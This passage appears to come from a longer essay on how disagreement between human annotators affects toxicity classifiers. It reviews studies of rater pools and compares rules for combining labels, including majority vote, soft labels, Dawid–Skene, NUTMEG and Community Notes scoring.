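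The differences were statistically significant for language, age and education, but not for gender (p = 0.83). However, the 20 runs reused the same few thousand comments with different reviewers. The pattern would therefore probably recur on these comments, but we can't tell from the p-values whether it would recur on others.

Wich, Widmer and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Abusive Language Datasets*, measured how strict individual reviewers were in the same data. They counted how often each person called a comment an attack when the majority didn't, and how often the reverse happened. Men and women differed significantly, but the two distributions were only about nine percentage points apart at their widest. Evidently, men and women can label slightly differently and still produce indistinguishable classifiers.

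### Specialised rater pools

Gender may be the wrong trait to test, since most comments have nothing to do with it. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw chose groups that toxic comments often target, and comments that mention those groups. They introduced the term "specialised rater pool" for raters recruited by stated identity rather than at random.

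A contractor recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identify as neither. Anyone who was both African American and LGBTQ went into only one of those two pools, and the researchers capped the share of such people in each. All candidates had to score at least 75% on a 50-question screening test. The researchers kept ambiguous questions about the two groups out of the test so that candidates wouldn't learn a "right" answer to what was being studied.

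Five people from each pool rated every one of the 25,500 comments from news sites, for 382,500 annotations in all. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. The raters scored each comment as −2 (very toxic), −1 (toxic), 0 (unsure), or 1 (not toxic).

On average, the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as more toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's. If the LGBTQ pool called 30% of comments toxic, the control pool would call 29.1% toxic. The difference between the control and African American pools was even smaller and not significant. Gaps were wider for "identity attack" (odds ratios of 0.905 for control against LGBTQ and 0.942 for control against African American) and widest for "threat" (0.820 and 0.714). For "insult", the African American pool was slightly less likely than the control pool to apply the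 label.

Even the significant results deserve some caution, because the regression had only three predictors, far too few to give each reviewer a separate baseline.

Large disagreements in opposite directions could cancel out in averages across all comments, so Goyal and colleagues also compared the pools comment by comment. The average ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one scale point on 12.4% of comments, and those of the LGBTQ and control pools differed by that much on 12.5%.

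### How much of the 12% is chance?

An average of five ratings moves around a lot. Suppose two panels of five come from the same pool, so that any gap between them is luck. How often their averages differ by a full point depends on how divided the pool is about the comment:

| How the pool rates the comment | Chance of a one-point gap |
|---|---|
| 10% toxic, 90% not toxic | 1% |
| 20% toxic, 80% not toxic | 4% |
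| 30% toxic, 70% not toxic | 8% |
| 50% toxic, 50% not toxic | 11% |
| 20% very toxic, 30% toxic, 50% not toxic | 26% |

A dataset with many divisive comments could therefore reach 12% even if the pools did not differ. This dataset probably has too few divisive comments for chance to account for the whole figure, since the researchers limited comments with high Perspective scores to 30% of the sample, but chance could still account for a large part of it.

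The disagreements also look a lot like chance. They ran about equally in both directions, and their rates were nearly the same for both specialised pools on every label (8.5% for both on insults, 0.8% for both on profanity). Part of that similarity arises because both pools were compared with the same five control ratings, so an unusual control panel affects both comparisons.

Of the comments with a one-point gap between the pools' average ratings, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those where the averages matched exactly. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for specialised pools. But they selected two-thirds of the comments for mentioning one of the groups, so 71% is close to the rate in the whole sample. The 50% figure may be lower only because the averages often match exactly on bland comments that everyone rates as harmless.

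The researchers took their examples from the 100 comments with the biggest gaps between the two pools. One comment noted that a killer was black and the victims white, and ended "Jus' sayin'". All five African American reviewers called it toxic, and none of the five control reviewers did. The pools plausibly did differ on this comment, but chance can also produce such splits. If each reviewer were equally likely to call a comment toxic or not for 5,100 of the comments (a fifth), chance alone would set all five reviewers in one pool against all five in the other on about ten of them.

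Because the dataset is public, anyone can measure how much of the disagreement between two pools is due to chance. For each comment, they can randomly split the pools' ten ratings into two sets of five, then count how often the two averages differ by a point. If the real pools differ by a point more often than that, the excess is due to a difference between the pools.

### Three classifiers and three test sets

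Goyal and colleagues then trained one classifier on each pool's ratings, using the share of the five reviewers who said "toxic" or "very toxic" as the target. They measured AUC on three existing test sets and compared the results with Perspective's, which was trained on far more data.

| Classifier | HateCheck | Civil Comments | Synthetic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the control pool | 0.746 | 0.903 | 0.973 |
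| Trained on the LGBTQ pool | 0.792 | 0.869 | 0.987 |
| Trained on the African American pool | 0.709 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Perspective | 0.664 | 0.974 | 0.994 |

On HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that researchers wrote to probe hate speech classifiers, the LGBTQ-trained model scored 0.046 higher than the control model. On Civil Comments, the news comments from which the study drew its own sample, it scored 0.034 lower. The African American-trained model scored lower than the control on HateCheck and slightly higher on Civil Comments. Specialised pools therefore had no general advantage in these results. The study also trained only one model per pool, whereas Binns and colleagues trained ten. Training several models on random subsets of the control pool would show how much these scores vary when identity plays no part.

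It also matters who labelled the test sets. Goyal and colleagues point out that neither Civil Comments nor HateCheck used specialised pools, so the general crowd decides which model counts as better. The LGBTQ-trained model scored 0.869, which could mean it is worse at finding toxic comments or that it learned a standard the crowd doesn't share. Only a test set labelled by LGBTQ reviewers could distinguish between these explanations. The researchers would like such test sets to become the norm, so that a score would come with a statement of whose judgment it reflects.

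A narrower test gives the clearest sign that the models learned something about identity. It mixes harmless comments that contain a word such as "gay" with toxic comments that don't, and checks whether the model ranks the toxic ones higher. A model does badly if it treats the word itself as toxic, the fault that made Jigsaw's early classifier flag "I am a gay man". The LGBTQ-trained model did better than the control model for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The African American-trained model did better than the control for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer".

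Individual scores show the same pattern. The control model gave 0.52 to a comment supporting gay marriage, while the LGBTQ-trained model gave it 0.12. The researchers selected this comment from those on which the models differed most, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

### Labels from the people a post targets

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) supplied the kind of test set that Goyal and colleagues lacked. They took machine-written statements about eight groups, including Muslims, women, and Black and Jewish people, and added invented surrounding conversation to many of them. That gave 6,822 posts. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders judged whether each post would be toxic to that group, and 828 American reviewers took part in all. The outsiders were therefore guessing at other people's reactions, which may have widened the gap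 between their labels and those of group members.

Panels of three insiders and panels of three outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Verdicts from panels this small vary even more by chance than those from panels of five. Agreement between raters (alpha) averaged about 0.36, and 40% of posts counted as toxic. With those figures, a standard model of how opinion varies between posts predicts that two random panels of three would disagree on roughly 23% of posts even if insiders and outsiders had identical standards. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that a real difference between the groups explains only a few percentage points of the disagreement.

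Insiders and outsiders do seem to judge posts differently, because their disagreements lean in particular directions. In posts about women and about LGBTQ, Jewish and Black people, outsiders more often saw harm that insiders didn't. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw.

The researchers then trained the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on each set of labels and tested it on 669 posts labeled by insiders.

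| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Majority of both | 74.9% |
| Insiders | 75.2% |

Labels from outsiders brought most of the improvement. Insiders' labels added another 2.9 points, or about 19 posts. If we assume, plausibly, that the two trained models disagreed on 100 of the 669 posts, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The gap between insiders' labels and the majority vote of all labelers is about two posts, which is negligible. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that labels from the targeted group should be the gold standard. That may be right as a claim about whose judgment should count, but this experiment gives it little support, because a mixed panel predicted insiders' verdicts just as well.

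### One classifier per doctor

The studies described so far averaged several reviewers' judgments before training a classifier. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier on each reviewer's ratings. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital rated how ill the patient was in each of the same 60 records, from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). The records gave heart rate, blood pressure, two measures of oxygen and the doses of two drugs. The researchers then ran all 11 classifiers on 2,600 readings from a Swiss hospital.

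The classifiers often disagreed, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.255 and a range from −0.01 to 0.48. They agreed less about patients who were about to leave intensive care alive than about patients who were about to die. One consultant's classifier labeled patients ready to leave least often, while two others did so far more often.

Some of the differences between the classifiers reflected differences in how the consultants rated patients. One consultant put 2 of the 60 patients in the middle category and 6 in the most severe, while another put 22 in the middle and 1 in the most severe. On the Swiss patients, the first consultant's classifier chose the middle category 1.4% of the time and the most severe 11.2%, while the second's chose the middle category 12.5% of the time and the most severe 1.5%. Both consultants had rated patients consistently enough for a classifier to reproduce their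 ratings well.

But 60 records are very few for five categories, and a classifier will also learn a consultant's accidental errors. If doctors change their answers roughly as often as the crowdworkers Abercrombie and colleagues retested, two sets of ratings from the same consultant on the same records could produce noticeably different classifiers. The researchers plan to study this but had no repeat ratings.

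Sylolypavan and colleagues also combined the consultants' ratings. A classifier trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 when tested against the Swiss patients' outcomes. One trained on the majority vote of only those consultants whose ratings a classifier could reproduce well scored 0.438. They recommend dropping the other consultants before taking a vote. However, this test counted a rating as correct only if it was an A for a patient who survived or an E for one who died, so a classifier that favoured the middle categories scored lower even when its ratings were sensible. In a version that also accepted less extreme ratings and used five hours of readings per patient, the advantage was slight.

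### When training keeps a difference

A classifier trained on one consultant's labels learns that person's standard. When hundreds of women label the data, the strict and lenient ones largely cancel out, leaving the small difference between the average woman and the average man. This is probably the main reason the consultants' classifiers diverged and the men's and women's didn't.

The same cancelling happens across comments. Training pushes a classifier's score towards the average label of all the comments it can't tell apart. If 1,000 comments contained the insult from the ten-reviewer example, and one person rated each, with the same flagging rates as before, members' labels would average 0.75, give or take 0.03, and outsiders' labels 0.17, give or take 0.02. A classifier trained on each group's labels would learn that group's average almost exactly, even though each label is one person's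 yes or no. If members were instead stricter than outsiders on half of the comments and equally more lenient on the other half, and nothing in the text showed which half a comment was in, both groups' labels would have the same average and both classifiers would learn the same score.

*Automated Classification of Circulating Tumor Cells and the Impact of Interobsever Variability* (Svensson, Hübler and Figge, 2015) shows that the effect of random disagreement in training labels depends partly on the type of classifier. Eleven people judged whether 617 microscope images showed a tumour cell, and they were unanimous on 365. The researchers labelled each of the other 252 with the answer of one randomly chosen person, trained classifiers on those images alone, and tested them on unanimous ones. Repeating the random draw would change about 81 of the 252 labels. Even so, one type of classifier,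 a random forest, reached 94% accuracy, compared with 98% when it trained on unanimous images. Another type, a support vector machine, fell from 96% to 81%.

Drawing a new person for every image made the disagreement random. Two of the 11 people always answered "no" when unsure, and a classifier trained only on labels from one of them could have learned to reject faint images. The test would hardly have revealed this, because nobody disagreed about the test images.

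Ordinary test scores can miss a learned difference for similar reasons. If only 1% of test comments contain the insult, reversing a classifier's labels on all of them changes its accuracy by at most one percentage point. AUC doesn't change at all if a stricter classifier gives comments higher scores but ranks them in the same order, even though a site that removes everything above a fixed score would remove more comments with that classifier. To find such differences, a developer has to test separately on the comments where they should appear, as Goyal and colleagues did with identity words.

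Mixing reviewers dilutes a group's standard even when the classifier could learn it. If members of the targeted group make up a tenth of the pool, their labels raise the average for the insulting comments only from 0.17 to 0.23. Training on their labels alone avoids this but discards everyone else's. Wich and colleagues propose grouping reviewers by how strictly they label, and differences in strictness are the ones a classifier is most likely to learn. Jury learning predicts each reviewer's labels separately, so the developer can choose the mix of reviewers afterwards.

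## What does each rule for combining judgments do with disagreement?

A classifier can learn a difference between groups of reviewers only if the rule for combining their judgments preserves it. In the ten-reviewer example, majority vote labels the comment "not toxic". Other rules, given the same ten answers, produce "toxic", a fraction, or a separate label for each group. The rules differ because they are based on different assumptions about why people disagree.

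### Majority vote when there is one right answer

The main argument for majority vote is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a yes-or-no question has one right answer, each reviewer finds it 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Three reviewers produce a correct majority if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78%. Five reviewers reach 84%, eleven reach 92%, and the figure approaches 100% as the panel grows. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the two answers are also equally likely beforehand, no other way of combining the judgments of equally accurate reviewers makes fewer mistakes.

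The theorem also implies that adding reviewers makes a majority vote less accurate when each reviewer is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three reviewers is right 35% of the time, and of five, 32%.

Reviewers' judgments usually aren't independent, even when the reviewers never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who share evidence, a language and a way of thinking tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a fifth of comments are sarcastic in a way that fools most people, so that each reviewer is right about 30% of those and 80% of the rest, or 70% overall. A majority vote of five reviewers is then right 79% of the time, compared with 84% if their judgments were independent. No panel, however large, gets past 81%, because a large panel gets nearly every sarcastic comment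 wrong.

Reviewers also need to be right more often than not within each category, which matters when one category is rare. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, prove a version of the theorem that requires enough competent reviewers for each category. If reviewers recognise 95% of harmless comments but only 40% of toxic ones, and a tenth of comments are toxic, each reviewer is right about 90% of the time. But a majority vote of five reviewers catches only 32% of the toxic comments, fewer than one reviewer would catch alone.

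### Majority vote when standards differ

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on what the reviewers decide, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Whether a comment is toxic may not be such a question, if "toxic" means that people find it toxic and people differ.

Suppose 20% of a pool of reviewers would each flag a certain comment with probability 0.9, and the other 80% with probability 0.3. The overall rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. A majority of five randomly chosen reviewers would flag the comment about 35% of the time, compared with about 21% for 25 reviewers and about 5% for 101. Adding reviewers normally reduces noise, but here it also makes the smaller group's judgment less likely to become the label.

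If the smaller group made up more than a third of the pool, the overall rate would exceed 0.5, and adding reviewers would instead make a "toxic" label more likely. The developer can therefore use a very large panel to learn, almost without error, whether the pool's average is above or below 0.5, but not whether the pool was the right one.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a problem for social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's conflicting preferences into one decision. The paper adds that people who never label anything may also have legitimate views about which labels a project should use and whose answers it should trust. Any rule that combines only reviewers' votes leaves those people out.

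### Any flag, a majority, or nearly everyone

Majority vote is one case of a more general rule that labels a comment toxic if at least a certain number of its reviewers flag it. For the comment with an overall rate of 0.42, the threshold affects the label more than most changes to the reviewer pool would.

| Flags required from five reviewers | Chance that the comment counts as toxic |
|---|---|
| One (any flag) | 93% |
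| Three (majority) | 35% |
| Four (supermajority) | 10% |
| Five (unanimity) | 1% |

An any-flag rule preserves the reaction of a small group, provided the panel includes someone from it, but it also preserves every reviewer's mistaken flags. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments, three reviewers together flag 14% of them and ten reviewers flag 40%. A dataset in which some comments have three reviewers and others have ten would apply different standards under the same rule. A supermajority rule suits cases where a false accusation does serious harm, but a group that makes up a fifth of the pool can rarely get a comment flagged unless reviewers outside the group agree.

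Developers can calculate a threshold from how bad they consider each kind of mistake. If missing a toxic comment is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one, flagging is the better choice whenever the probability of toxicity exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The share of reviewers who flag a comment is only a rough substitute for that probability, but the calculation at least makes developers state how they weigh the two mistakes. Majority vote implies that the mistakes are equally bad, which few people who run a moderation system believe.

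In Singer and colleagues' results on a set of Jigsaw comments with about 20 judgments each, majority vote recovered 91.6% of the items that the reference labels put in the rarer category. PLAT, a method designed for rare categories, recovered all of them but raised so many false alarms that its F1 score, averaged over the two categories, was 0.743, compared with 0.975 for majority vote.

### Soft labels

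A soft label lets the developer put off choosing a threshold. If four of ten reviewers flag a comment, its label is 0.4, and training typically adjusts the classifier's score s to reduce

loss = −0.4 log s − 0.6 log(1 − s)

This loss is smallest when s = 0.4. With the hard label "not toxic", the loss is −log(1 − s), which is smallest when s = 0. A classifier trained on soft labels can therefore learn that people disagree about comments like this one, while one trained on majority votes learns to treat them as not toxic.

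Whoever uses the classifier has to make the postponed decision. A site that removes everything scoring above 0.5 will leave the comment up, as it would have under majority vote, while a site that sets the limit at 0.3 will remove it. Setting the limit later is useful because each site can choose its own without collecting new labels.

A soft label can't distinguish disagreement between reviewers from each reviewer's own uncertainty. The expected label is 0.4 if four of ten reviewers would always flag a comment and six never would, but it is also 0.4 if all ten are unsure and each would flag it four times in ten. A soft label depends on who the reviewers are as much as a majority vote does.

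### Expert adjudication

Many projects collect two judgments and send the item to an expert if they differ. The expert reviews only the disputed items, but one person then decides all of their labels. For the comment that 42% of the pool would flag, two random reviewers agree to flag it 18% of the time, agree to clear it 34% of the time, and split the remaining 49% (the figures are rounded). Its total chance of a "toxic" label is 66% if the expert would flag it and 18% if the expert would clear it, a larger difference than any realistic change to the rest of the pool would make.

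The expert also never sees a comment that both reviewers cleared, so a harm that ordinary reviewers tend to miss will stay unlabelled. Such misses may be common, since Google's safety experts were often stricter than the crowd in the DICES data.

Adjudication makes most sense when the expert knows something the reviewers don't, such as a medical fact or the details of a policy. On matters of taste, the expert is just another person with their own standard. Treating the expert as infallible also distorts estimates of the reviewers' accuracy, because each of the expert's mistakes counts against the reviewers who got the item right.

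### Dawid–Skene

A developer can estimate who is reliable from the labels themselves instead of naming an expert. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to do this for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers when taking the same patient's history, with no way to check which is true.

Their model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody sees. Each category has a prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to it. Each reviewer has a confusion matrix, a table giving the chance of each answer for each possible true label. Once the true label is fixed, the reviewers' answers are independent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

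P(truth is k, given the answers) ∝ prevalence of k × P(first reviewer's answer, if the truth is k) × P(second reviewer's answer, if the truth is k) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so each category's probability is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all categories.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which this overrules a majority. Category 1 has a prevalence of 0.2 and category 2 a prevalence of 0.8. Two reviewers answer 1 and a third answers 2. If the truth is 1, these answers have probabilities of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If the truth is 2, they have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The products are

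- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

so category 1 has a probability of only 11% despite winning the vote. Category 2's higher prevalence accounts for some of this. But even if the two were equally common, category 1 would reach only 34%, because the third reviewer hardly ever answers 2 when the truth is 1.

In practice nobody knows the confusion matrices at the start. Estimating them requires the true labels, and estimating the true labels requires the matrices. The EM algorithm (short for expectation-maximisation) gets around this by alternating:

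1. As a first guess, set each item's probability of belonging to a category to the share of reviewers who chose that category.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional true labels. For each reviewer and each true label, calculate how often the reviewer gave each answer. Average the probabilities over all items to estimate the prevalences.
3. Put the new matrices and prevalences into Bayes' rule and recalculate every item's probabilities.
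4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and software from the labelling company Toloka still estimates the model this way.

The formula becomes simpler with two equally common categories and reviewers who are equally accurate on both. If a reviewer has accuracy a, a flag multiplies the odds that the comment is toxic by a/(1 − a), and a clearance divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

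log odds of toxic = sum of log(a/(1 − a)) over reviewers who flag − the same sum over reviewers who clear

Each reviewer's weight is therefore log(a/(1 − a)). An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of log 9, or 2.20. An accuracy of 0.6 gives log 1.5, or 0.41, so five such reviewers have a combined weight of 2.03. One reviewer with an accuracy of 0.9 outweighs these five, but not six. If everyone is equally accurate, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to majority vote. A reviewer who guesses at random has an accuracy of 0.5 and a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so the model counts that person's answers as evidence for the opposite label. Passonneau and Carpenter note that this fails if too many reviewers are usually wrong, because the model then can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

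### How consistent dissenters lose weight

Dawid–Skene estimates how closely each reviewer matches a consensus built from the reviewers' own judgments, so it doesn't measure accuracy directly. Suppose ten people judge every comment in a dataset, and each applies their own standard without error. Eight share one standard, two share another, and the standards conflict on a fifth of the comments.

In the first round, the eight reviewers' answer has a vote share of 0.8 on each conflicting comment, and the two reviewers' answer has 0.2. Averaged over all comments, the eight get an estimated accuracy of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the two get 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. These accuracies give odds of about four billion to one in favour of the eight on each conflicting comment. In the second round, the eight therefore score 1.00 and the two score 0.80, because the model now classifies a fifth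 of the two reviewers' answers as errors.

A model that uses the full confusion matrix weighs a dissenter's flags and clearances separately, but the outcome is similar. Suppose the two dissenters are simply stricter than the other reviewers. The model gives their flags little weight, because they flag many comments that the others clear, and gives their clearances a lot of weight. It uses both as evidence about the other reviewers' standard, which the dissenters don't share. Xu and Jurgens note more generally that models in this family attribute disagreement to unreliable reviewers and not to ambiguous items.

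That assumption is reasonable when the question has a correct answer. On 16 two-category datasets, Singer and colleagues found that Dawid–Skene recovered an average of 81% of items in the rarer category, compared with 73% for majority vote. Their own model, which also estimates how hard each item is, recovered 86%. Its accuracy averaged over both categories was barely higher than Dawid–Skene's (0.847 against 0.844), so much of the gain came from assigning more items to the rarer category. All these scores measure agreement with reference labels. A biopsy can supply the reference label for a tumour, but the reference for toxicity is somebody's standard, so a rule that suppresses dissent from that standard will score well.

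### One truth per group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) still estimates how reliable each reviewer is, but it assumes each comment has a separate true label for each subgroup of reviewers instead of a single true label. In this model, a reviewer either gives their subgroup's true label or "spams", which means answering out of personal habit regardless of the comment. A reviewer who disagrees with the pool as a whole but agrees with their subgroup can therefore still count as reliable.

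The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data with known correct answers. They created 150 reviewers, split 80/20 between two groups, and 500 items with five judgments each. They varied how often the groups held different views and how often reviewers spammed. NUTMEG's estimates of reviewers' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model that assumes each item has one correct label. As the groups' views diverged, NUTMEG still recovered most of the smaller group's labels, while the methods that assume one correct label increasingly got them wrong.

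Estimating a small group's labels still takes a lot of data. Five people drawn at random from an 80/20 pool include nobody from the smaller group a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). NUTMEG can guess the missing labels from other items on which the remaining groups gave the same labels. Five judgments per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the smaller group's labels when it made up 30% of the pool, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%. Recruiting more people from the small group would be cheaper than tripling the number of judgments on every item.

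The simulation favours NUTMEG because the simulated reviewers behave as the model assumes, with everyone in a group who makes an effort giving the same answer. But the real reviewers in D3CODE agreed with people from their own region only slightly more than with people from elsewhere. If a group's members hold different standards, NUTMEG will treat the minority within the group much as Dawid–Skene treats the minority within the whole pool.

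On real data from the POPQUORN dataset, training on NUTMEG's labels helped classifiers predict each group's politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that disagreement over offensiveness doesn't follow the demographic lines they used. Maurer and colleagues found the same in their reanalysis. NUTMEG also produces several labels per comment, so a site that must either remove a comment or leave it up still needs a rule for choosing among them.

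### Weighting groups, or requiring them to agree

One such rule gives each group equal weight, however many reviewers it has. In the ten-reviewer example, 3/4 of the targeted group's members and 1/6 of the outsiders flag the comment, so the label is (0.75 + 0.17)/2, or 0.46. That is higher than the 0.40 share of all reviewers who flag it, but members would need 57% of the total weight for the label to reach one half. If a developer instead weighted the groups by their share of a site's users, a targeted group that was a small minority of users would barely affect the label.

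When groups are weighted equally, recruiting more people from one group no longer shifts the expected label. But the label becomes noisy when a group has few reviewers. If one reviewer belongs to a group and the other nine don't, half of the label depends on that one person. Finer groups make this worse. Two genders, five ethnic groups and three age bands give 30 combinations, far more than ten reviewers can fill. The developer also has to decide which groups count, and reviewers who belong to several of them may not fit the scheme.

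A stricter rule requires agreement across groups. A comment might count as toxic only if most members and most outsiders flag it, which would leave the example comment unflagged. Or it might count as safe only if most people in both groups clear it, which would make the same comment toxic. The results differ because each version assigns a different default label when the groups disagree.

### Community Notes

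The largest system that works this way is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. By default, no note appears. X uses this rule to choose which notes to publish, not to train a toxicity classifier, but developers could apply it to any set of ratings.

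X doesn't ask raters about their politics. It infers who disagrees with whom from the ratings, which count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The core model predicts the rating that person u gives note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

As *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains, μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generous the rater is. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms. A note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to count as helpful. It counts as not helpful at −0.08 or below, and anything in between "needs more ratings".

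A small example shows why this rewards agreement across camps. Suppose raters fall into two camps, with f_u = 1 and f_u = −1, and that μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone. One camp gives a note an average rating of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05. Ignoring the penalties described below, the model has to satisfy

0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0.95
0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0.05

so i_n = 0.20 and f_n = 0.45. The note fails. It would fail even if 90 of its 100 ratings came from the first camp, which would give it a plain average of 0.86. A note that both camps rate 0.80 has an i_n of 0.50 and passes, despite its lower average. In this simple case, i_n is the midpoint between the two camps minus the baseline, so the rule amounts to equal weight per group, with groups that the model has found for itself and a high threshold.

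Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes what the penalties add. The fitting procedure penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n, so the model prefers to attribute support to a shared viewpoint. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings, as if every note started with about nine ratings that added nothing to its score:

i_n = (average rating left over after the other terms) × k/(k + 8.97)

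where k is the number of ratings. A note with a leftover average of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an average of 0.6 needs 18. Further conditions apply, including an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and X now runs several other scoring models alongside this one.

Under this formula, a "helpful" rating can lower a note's score. When a note is close to the threshold, a new rating raises its score only if the part that the other terms don't predict exceeds 0.40. Suppose those terms predict a rating of 0.7 from a generous rater who shares the note's viewpoint. If that person rates the note "helpful", which counts as 1, the unpredicted part is 0.3, and the score falls.

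### What Community Notes publishes and misses

The notes that pass seem to be accurate and effective. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and other studies in which notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. But X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which adopted X's approach in 2025, publishes 6%. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024.

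*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that posts get about 50% fewer reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appears after about 48 hours. The effect of delay probably explains why the programme can have large effects on the posts it reaches but, according to research that Laprevotte cites, has only slightly reduced overall engagement with misinformation.

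The system can leave a note unpublished because raters disagree about it or because too few have rated it. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that met every condition of the core model except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would have passed if further ratings had resembled the ones they already had. Among those old enough to judge, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

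Laprevotte proposes also publishing any note whose ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes X has already published. On past data, this rule would have added about 36,000 notes to the 92,000 X published. When X showed notes to people at random, 85.8% of their verdicts on the added notes were favourable, compared with 90.8% on the notes X had published.

The proposal would also change who can manipulate the system. Requiring agreement gives each side nearly a veto, so blocking a note is easier than promoting one. Laprevotte estimates that one established account can now suppress 24.4% of the notes it targets, while five accounts working together can push through only 4.0%. Under the proposal, he estimates, one account could suppress 5.6% and five could push through 17.7%.

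A cross-group rule also requires agreement only across the divisions it represents. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 213 million ratings, using two scales of viewpoint instead of one. The first matched left–right politics. The second, which they interpret as trust in institutions, was largely separate from the first, and including it improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen. Among heavily rated notes that caused little political disagreement, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

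X may still have been right to reject the second kind. Their i_n was also low in the two-scale model, so adding a scale wouldn't be enough to publish them, and some may just be less helpful. But when left and right agree on a note and people with different views of public health agencies don't, the note has bridged one real disagreement and not the other. Someone has to decide which disagreements a note must bridge, and by using a single scale, X makes that decision without anyone having to discuss it.

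Raters may also change their behaviour because of the rule. In September 2022, the programme began scoring raters on how often they matched a note's eventual status, and newcomers needed a high enough score before they could write notes. Like Dawid–Skene, this treats agreement with the outcome as reliability, but here the raters know they are being scored on it. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and whether they shared the note's viewpoint also fell, from 0.79 to 0.53.

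The researchers conclude that people in the minority began to conform. That is plausible, and early users, who had experienced the change, shifted more than new ones. But Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, within weeks of the change, and much else about the site and its users changed as a result. Ratings would also have become less partisan if people had become fairer judges, so the figures alone can't show that the scoring system suppressed honest dissent.

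### The ten reviewers under every rule

The table applies each rule to the original panel. The last column shows the expected result for a panel of six members and four outsiders, if each group flags at the same rate as in the original panel. The Dawid–Skene rows assume that toxic and harmless comments are equally common. The Community Notes row treats a flag as a "helpful" rating and members and outsiders as the two camps. It also sets the baseline to zero, the assumption most favourable to flagging.

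| Rule | Four members, six outsiders | Six members, four outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not toxic (4 flags) | Uncertain (5.2 flags expected) |
| Any flag | Toxic | Toxic |
| Two-thirds supermajority | Not toxic (needs 7 flags) | Probably not toxic |
| Soft label | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Expert adjudication | The expert's opinion | The expert's opinion |
| Dawid–Skene, if members score 0.6 and outsiders 0.8 | Not toxic (under 1% likely to be toxic) | Not toxic (8%) |
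| Dawid–Skene, if members score 0.9 and outsiders 0.6 | Toxic (94%) | Toxic (over 99%) |
| NUTMEG | Toxic for members, not toxic for outsiders | The same |
| Equal weight per group | Not toxic (0.46) | Not toxic (0.46) |
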